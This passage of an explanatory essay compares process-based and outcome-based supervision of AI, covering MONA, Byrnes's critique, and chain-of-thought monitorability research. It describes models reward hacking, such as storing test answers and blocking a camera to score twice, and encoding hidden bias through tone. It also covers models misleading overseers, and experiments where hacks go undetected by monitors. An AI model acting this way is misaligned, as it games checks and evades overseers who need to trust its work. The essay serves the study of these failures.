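Farquhar and colleagues explain the result with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from an act to the state it produces, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its act, through that thing, to a reward that counts. Under ordinary training, such chains pass through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they pass only through the state the act immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

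The approval is still on that list, so the agent has an incentive to mislead the overseer. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent might stumble on a long-term trick without any incentive to look for one, though they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for tricks.

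### What foresight costs

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total. Some of the reward it gives up may be worth having. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, made a move that baffled expert commentators and later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging in advance would probably have marked this "Move 37" as a blunder. The score in Go is also hard to fake, so judging by the result worked better there. Uesato and colleagues reach a similar rule of thumb, to use outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback otherwise.

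How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the future reward expected from the best possible policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future reward expected from a human expert, MONA does at least as well as the expert. These results assume perfect optimisation and exact forecasts, which nobody has. In 2025 the researchers proposed MONA for much more capable systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of the day.

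Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, is more pessimistic. He analysed the same idea before DeepMind's experiments, in the form he had learned from Holden Karnofsky. His example is an AI asked to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use. It thinks, prints its next step, carries the step out, and thinks again, while people occasionally audit a printout. At first Byrnes found the word "process" close to misleading, because the printouts look like a process but each one is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw.

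He concluded that process-based supervision didn't depend on seeing the AI's thinking. The AI thinks without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. Auditors sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training uses that judgement to adjust only what the AI has done since its previous proposal. If the AI thinks for five hours and then proposes an email, the supervision is still process-based even if nobody reads the thinking, because the training signal never depends on real-world consequences.

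Byrnes accepts that this solves one problem, since an AI that did better at its task by gaining a little illicit influence would not have that behaviour reinforced. But the training teaches it to make proposals look better than they are, and its explanations might gradually turn into disinformation where auditors can't check them. He thinks this is much less bad than an AI learning to escape.

He worries more about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes unintended behaviour in other situations. An AI needs expectations about the future to predict what auditors will approve, and it may come to care about the future itself. Training won't correct this as long as those desires also help it pass the next audit. So an AI trained only on the next step could still have long-term aims.

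Byrnes's strongest objection is that judging an output before it takes effect makes the AI less useful. He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, each time she is about to send an email, that the world will end when she presses "send" and that her boss will then judge the unsent message. She cares only how the email looks, not whether it works. Suppose an AI with that attitude is designing an aeroplane and could ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Accepting the question when she sees it isn't enough either. Byrnes argues that the audit has to be able to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar-looking proposals, because nothing else pushes the AI towards the useful one.

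The auditor also has trouble judging whether the AI needs to buy information. The AI might propose spending $225 on a laser-safety standard because it is unsure of the rules. The auditor can check whether she is unsure of them, but not whether the AI is. Byrnes suspects that these handicaps together could prevent a very capable AI from doing anything significant.

The programming experiment gives some reason to doubt the claim about a million proposals. The overseer didn't reward variety in the tests, yet the MONA model wrote fairly varied ones, presumably because it had learned to do so before this training. A model that already behaves well may not need an auditor who can identify the best step. Byrnes says his view assumes systems that learn mainly by reinforcement and may not apply to language models. The experiment doesn't test his point about context, because a task with two steps has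 almost no history for an auditor to miss.

### Does redescription remove the difference?

Earlier, counting the whole trace as the outcome turned any judgement of the steps into a judgement of the outcome. Doing so has much less effect on the distinction between judging an output before it takes effect and judging it afterwards.

A grader judges a proof on the page. A school that uses a program to set fraction exercises judges the program after a month, by how many exercises the pupils get right. Someone could call the proof an outcome, because it is what the solver hands in, or call the month of use part of the program's process, or count everything that happened in the classroom as part of the artifact. Under any of these descriptions, the grader would still have only the page to go on, and the school's verdict would still depend on the pupils, so a program that sets easy exercises would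 still raise its score.

One way to check if the timing matters is to ask whether the verdict on the same submitted text could change with later events. A flu outbreak that empties the classroom may lower the program's score, but it won't affect the proof's grade, which was settled before the outbreak. These answers stay the same whichever part we call the output.

Where a step ends is a choice. Farquhar and colleagues could have treated writing the tests and writing the program as one step. MONA would then have optimised the two together, and with the invented scores above, the easy tests would again have earned 1.1 against 0.8. That would have changed the training, because the program's reward would have counted towards the tests. If they had only called the pair "one step" without changing how credit was assigned, the model would have learned the same thing as before.

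Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A developer who reports using MONA therefore tells readers little unless she also reports how long each step is. If a single step covers nine months of work, the supervision is process-based only in the sense that someone inspected the work before release.

### Tests that run the code

Running a program's tests means observing some of its effects, so strictly by the definition, a test result is outcome feedback. But it often works more like inspection. If the tests are fixed and the program always gives the same output for the same input, the program's text determines the result. A patient reader could work it out by hand, and nothing that happens afterwards can change it.

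However, a running program can tamper with its own grading, which a written proof can't do. It might edit the test file or overwrite the record of its score. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, prevents this if it works. Farquhar and colleagues similarly point out that an agent trained on simulated results has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out, though it can exploit anything the simulator includes.

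Whether testing a program counts as inspecting it therefore depends on what the program can affect before the verdict. Running fixed tests in a sealed sandbox is close to reading the code, whereas judging the program by bug reports after a month of use is clearly hindsight. The tests in the programming experiment looked fixed by the time the program ran, but the same model had written them one step earlier.

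### Approval that draws on past outcomes

A supervisor who approves a hire uses judgement she learned from earlier hires. Her approval still isn't outcome-based, because she gives it before the new employee starts, so his performance can't affect it. But an approver who has learned to predict a flawed measure may approve an act because she expects it to score well, even if it would do so by cheating.

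Farquhar and colleagues found a version of this in a second environment. A model rewrote a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training beat that because the model, without mentioning nationality, described the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones and then used the tone to decide. With MONA, the average score stayed at about 0.4.

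The researchers then gave the rewritten text to a separate copy of the model, which training left unchanged, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the new approval for the rewriting step. The optimisation was as short-sighted as before, but the model learned to steer the copy through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned.

They set out a range of ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

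| Source of the approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | Rules out plans she couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the act will be | Rules out plans whose value she can't see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | May predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
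| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | The agent can nudge her into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can exploit whatever the simulator includes |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The prediction market is an awkward case for the causal reading. Traders bet before anything happens, so the act's effects can't affect the verdict. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly expect a high score and bid the price up. Ought's in-between adviser, which chooses by predicted long-term measures, has the same weakness. Judging in advance prevents tampering with the verdict, but it doesn't help if the judge is forecasting the wrong thing.

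Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval that a program had learned from past runs. The test used DeepMind's third environment, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. In DeepMind's released data, ordinary training produced this trick 91.5% of the time. MONA, with approval calculated from a policy that did the task properly, never produced it and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

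Heath replaced that ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled runs. One estimated the chance that a move came from a run with the intended behaviour, the other the chance that it came from a run with the trick, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. The absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat with two.

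## If the proof is the output, is the model's hidden reasoning the process?

Current models usually write a long text before the proof or program they submit. Given the numerator theorem, a model might write a page of attempts and corrections, then four lines of Lean. Lean checks only the four lines. The page before them is hidden reasoning, which developers often call the chain of thought. "Hidden" means only that the text isn't part of the artifact, and the developer can usually still read it.

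When the task was to give a number, "process" meant the working. When the output is a proof, "process" could mean the steps of the proof, the model's hidden reasoning, or the arithmetic inside the network that produces each piece of text.

| What "process" refers to | Example from the numerator task | What Lean's acceptance settles |
|---|---|---|
| The steps of the proof | 5x − 6x = −14 | Every step is valid |
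| The hidden reasoning | A page of attempts and corrections | Nothing |
| The computation inside the network | The arithmetic behind each token | Nothing |

### What an accepted proof leaves open

Lean could accept the same four-line proof whether the hidden reasoning before it was a correct derivation, the seven-line trace with two sign errors, or a list of guesses that stopped when 14 worked. The hidden reasoning isn't part of the artifact Lean checks, so even a complete check of the proof doesn't tell us whether that reasoning was correct.

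This is harmless to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A model that loses a minus sign in its draft and restores it in the proof has still proved the theorem. The gap matters more when the checker is weaker than Lean. If a program passes its tests by storing the expected answers, as `constant` does, the hidden reasoning may reveal this when the test results don't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat in its hidden reasoning.

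Reading the hidden reasoning still doesn't show everything the network did. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They were especially cautious about areas where a system might deceive people. They still saw a use for written reasoning, because people can supervise steps in ordinary language but not repeated calculations on activations.

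Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, separate two properties of hidden reasoning. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the output. It is monitorable if a monitor, usually another language model, can use it to detect misbehaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful, since a text might help a monitor predict what a model will do without causing the model to do it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the causal requirement explicit. In a faithful model, the information that determines the answer should pass from the question to the answer only through the written reasoning.

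### Why some developers don't grade hidden reasoning

A developer could grade the hidden reasoning as well as the proof, which would supply the missing label. But the model might then learn to write hidden reasoning that the grader scores highly, whether or not the text still helps predict what the model will do. Any judge who reads the steps of a proof faces the same problem, but a proof that Lean accepts is valid regardless of why the model wrote it. Hidden reasoning is useful to a monitor mainly as evidence about the model, and training it to look good can make that evidence unreliable.

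*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why hidden reasoning that nobody grades may be revealing. Like activations, it may contain things that training discourages a model from showing in its output, such as an intention to misbehave. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published one of the main experiments on grading hidden reasoning. According to Yan and Hewitt's summary of this and similar work, researchers found that training models against monitors to suppress misbehaviour could make their hidden reasoning harder to monitor.

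OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders and monitoring live for misaligned actions. A monitor can therefore read the hidden reasoning and raise an alarm, but a grader's opinion of it shouldn't affect the reward.

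Developers haven't always avoided grading hidden reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some graders had seen the hidden reasoning of models it later released. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expected that enough of this pressure would do damage, and it kept its policy against such grading. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

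Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. So when a developer says it grades only outputs, it is describing a policy, and outsiders need some evidence that the training software follows it.

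### How a reward for the output reaches the hidden text

Even when the graders see only the output, training usually changes the hidden reasoning too. Yan and Hewitt use a common method in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same question. Each attempt i consists of hidden reasoning followed by an output. The checker reads the output and gives a reward Rᵢ, and subtracting the group's average reward gives the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ. The update to the network is then

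Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(zᵢₜ | the question and all earlier tokens),

where zᵢₜ is token t of attempt i, π is the probability the model gives that token, and ∇ is the direction in which to adjust the network's numbers to make the token more likely. The reward depends only on the output, but the sum over t includes every token in the attempt.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the numerator theorem and Lean accepts one. The average reward is 0.25, so the accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If the accepted attempt has 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and 100 tokens of proof, all 1,100 get a weight of 0.75. Training therefore makes a lost minus sign in the hidden reasoning more likely too, even though Lean checks only the proof.

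Over many attempts, training reduces mistakes that usually lead to rejected proofs and reinforces habits that help get proofs accepted, whether or not those habits make the hidden reasoning easier to follow. Uesato and colleagues made the same point about the solution containing "2 days in a day", whose steps didn't need to be correct or understandable because training rewarded only the answer.

A developer could leave the hidden tokens out of the update, but then the model would no longer learn directly which drafts lead to good proofs. Leaving them out also wouldn't fully separate the two texts, because the same network writes both, and changing it to improve the proof can change the draft. Yan and Hewitt credit Jacob Drori and colleagues (2025) with identifying this as a way models could become harder to monitor.

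### Experiments that graded only the output

The effect on hidden reasoning can be good. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for accuracy and format, varying the training data and testing the models as training went on. Most of the tests added a hint or similar change to a question, then measured whether a monitor could detect its influence from the hidden reasoning. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly doesn't flag. A monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.25.

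| Training data | Best gain in score, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are the highest values reached in the first 300 steps, so chance will have inflated them somewhat. The averages also hide some losses. One model, trained only on science, became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. Models that got better at the tasks didn't reliably become more monitorable.

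Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the question. They didn't find that answers depended more on the written reasoning, so a monitor's better score is weak evidence that the reasoning has become more faithful.

At a larger scale, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor at the scales then in use, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) later reported that OpenAI finds monitoring harder as models become more capable. OpenAI proposed that the safety criteria for crossing a first capability threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the models. These positions are compatible, because monitoring could get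 harder for reasons other than training on outputs.

Yan and Hewitt tested what happens when the reward for the output is wrong. For each of three tasks, they trained one copy of a model with a reward that matched the instructions and another with a reward that favoured something else. Both copies saw the same prompts, and neither reward depended on the hidden reasoning. The table shows averages over three models, each trained three times. A "hack" is an output that does better under the wrong reward than under the right one.

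| Task | Right reward favours | Wrong reward favours | Hacks after training on the wrong reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write within a word limit | Answers within the limit | Answers over the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | The response from a Gemini model | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write a program | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.16 |

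The copies that were trained on the correct reward hacked 14% of the time on programs and never on the other tasks. The monitor's score, an adjusted version of the one Xiong and colleagues used, was low because the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. A stronger monitor model did only a little better than a weaker one, so much of the problem was that the hidden reasoning lacked the relevant information.

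Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model mostly reasons about the task in the prompt, while training shapes the output to suit the reward. The prompt and the reward were in effect two different task descriptions, and the hidden reasoning followed the prompt. Yan and Hewitt also removed the limit from the word-limit task's prompt so that the instructions no longer contradicted the reward. The average score stayed about the same, at 0.19, although one of the three models did better.

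Despite the paper's title, the monitor's scores mostly stayed low during training rather than falling from a high starting point. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to hack without revealing it in their hidden reasoning, but not that output grading ruins hidden reasoning that was once informative. The wrong rewards were also extreme, and a developer would probably notice one that required programs to fail a test. Xiong and colleagues' higher scores don't contradict this result, because their hints were in the question. Yan and Hewitt point out that a monitor can catch these by spotting a mention of the hint. A preference learned from the reward isn't in the question, so the monitor has no hint to look for.

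### Which text comes under pressure

When the task changes from "give the number" to "prove that the number is 14", the working becomes the output, and a reasoning model will first write a draft that nobody grades. Shao and colleagues moved some of a model's checking into the output by making it follow each proof with a graded self-assessment. A developer could also ask for the whole draft as output, but that would put the draft under the same grading pressure as the proof, and the computation inside the network would still be hidden.

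Even if the task description names only the proof as the output, training can also change the hidden reasoning, because the same network writes both. Researchers have to measure the reasoning to know whether and how it changed, and OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

Yan and Hewitt tried to repair the damage without grading the hidden reasoning. They showed another model examples of outputs and their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward favoured. They then repeated the training with this description added to the prompt in half the attempts, but updated the model as though the description hadn't been there. The monitor's rate of catching hacks rose from 18% to 85%, and its average score from 0.13 to 0.37. Hacking fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made the hacking visible. The monitor also raised more false alarms about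 models trained on the right reward, especially in the task of scoring two responses.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should train for monitorability directly, as well as protecting hidden reasoning from pressure. Their method increases the mutual information between the hidden reasoning and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The method doesn't require judging whether the reasoning is good. In three models whose hidden reasoning had become less informative, it recovered most or all of the lost monitorability.

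*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) goes further and labels the hidden reasoning separately. One checker judges the answer, and a separate monitor, which stays fixed during training, judges the reasoning. This is supervision of the hidden reasoning, so it runs the risk that led OpenAI to keep its graders away from that text. The researchers also tested the trained models with three other monitors not used in training. This sensible precaution helps to show whether the hidden reasoning has become more informative or has only come to suit the monitor that graded it.
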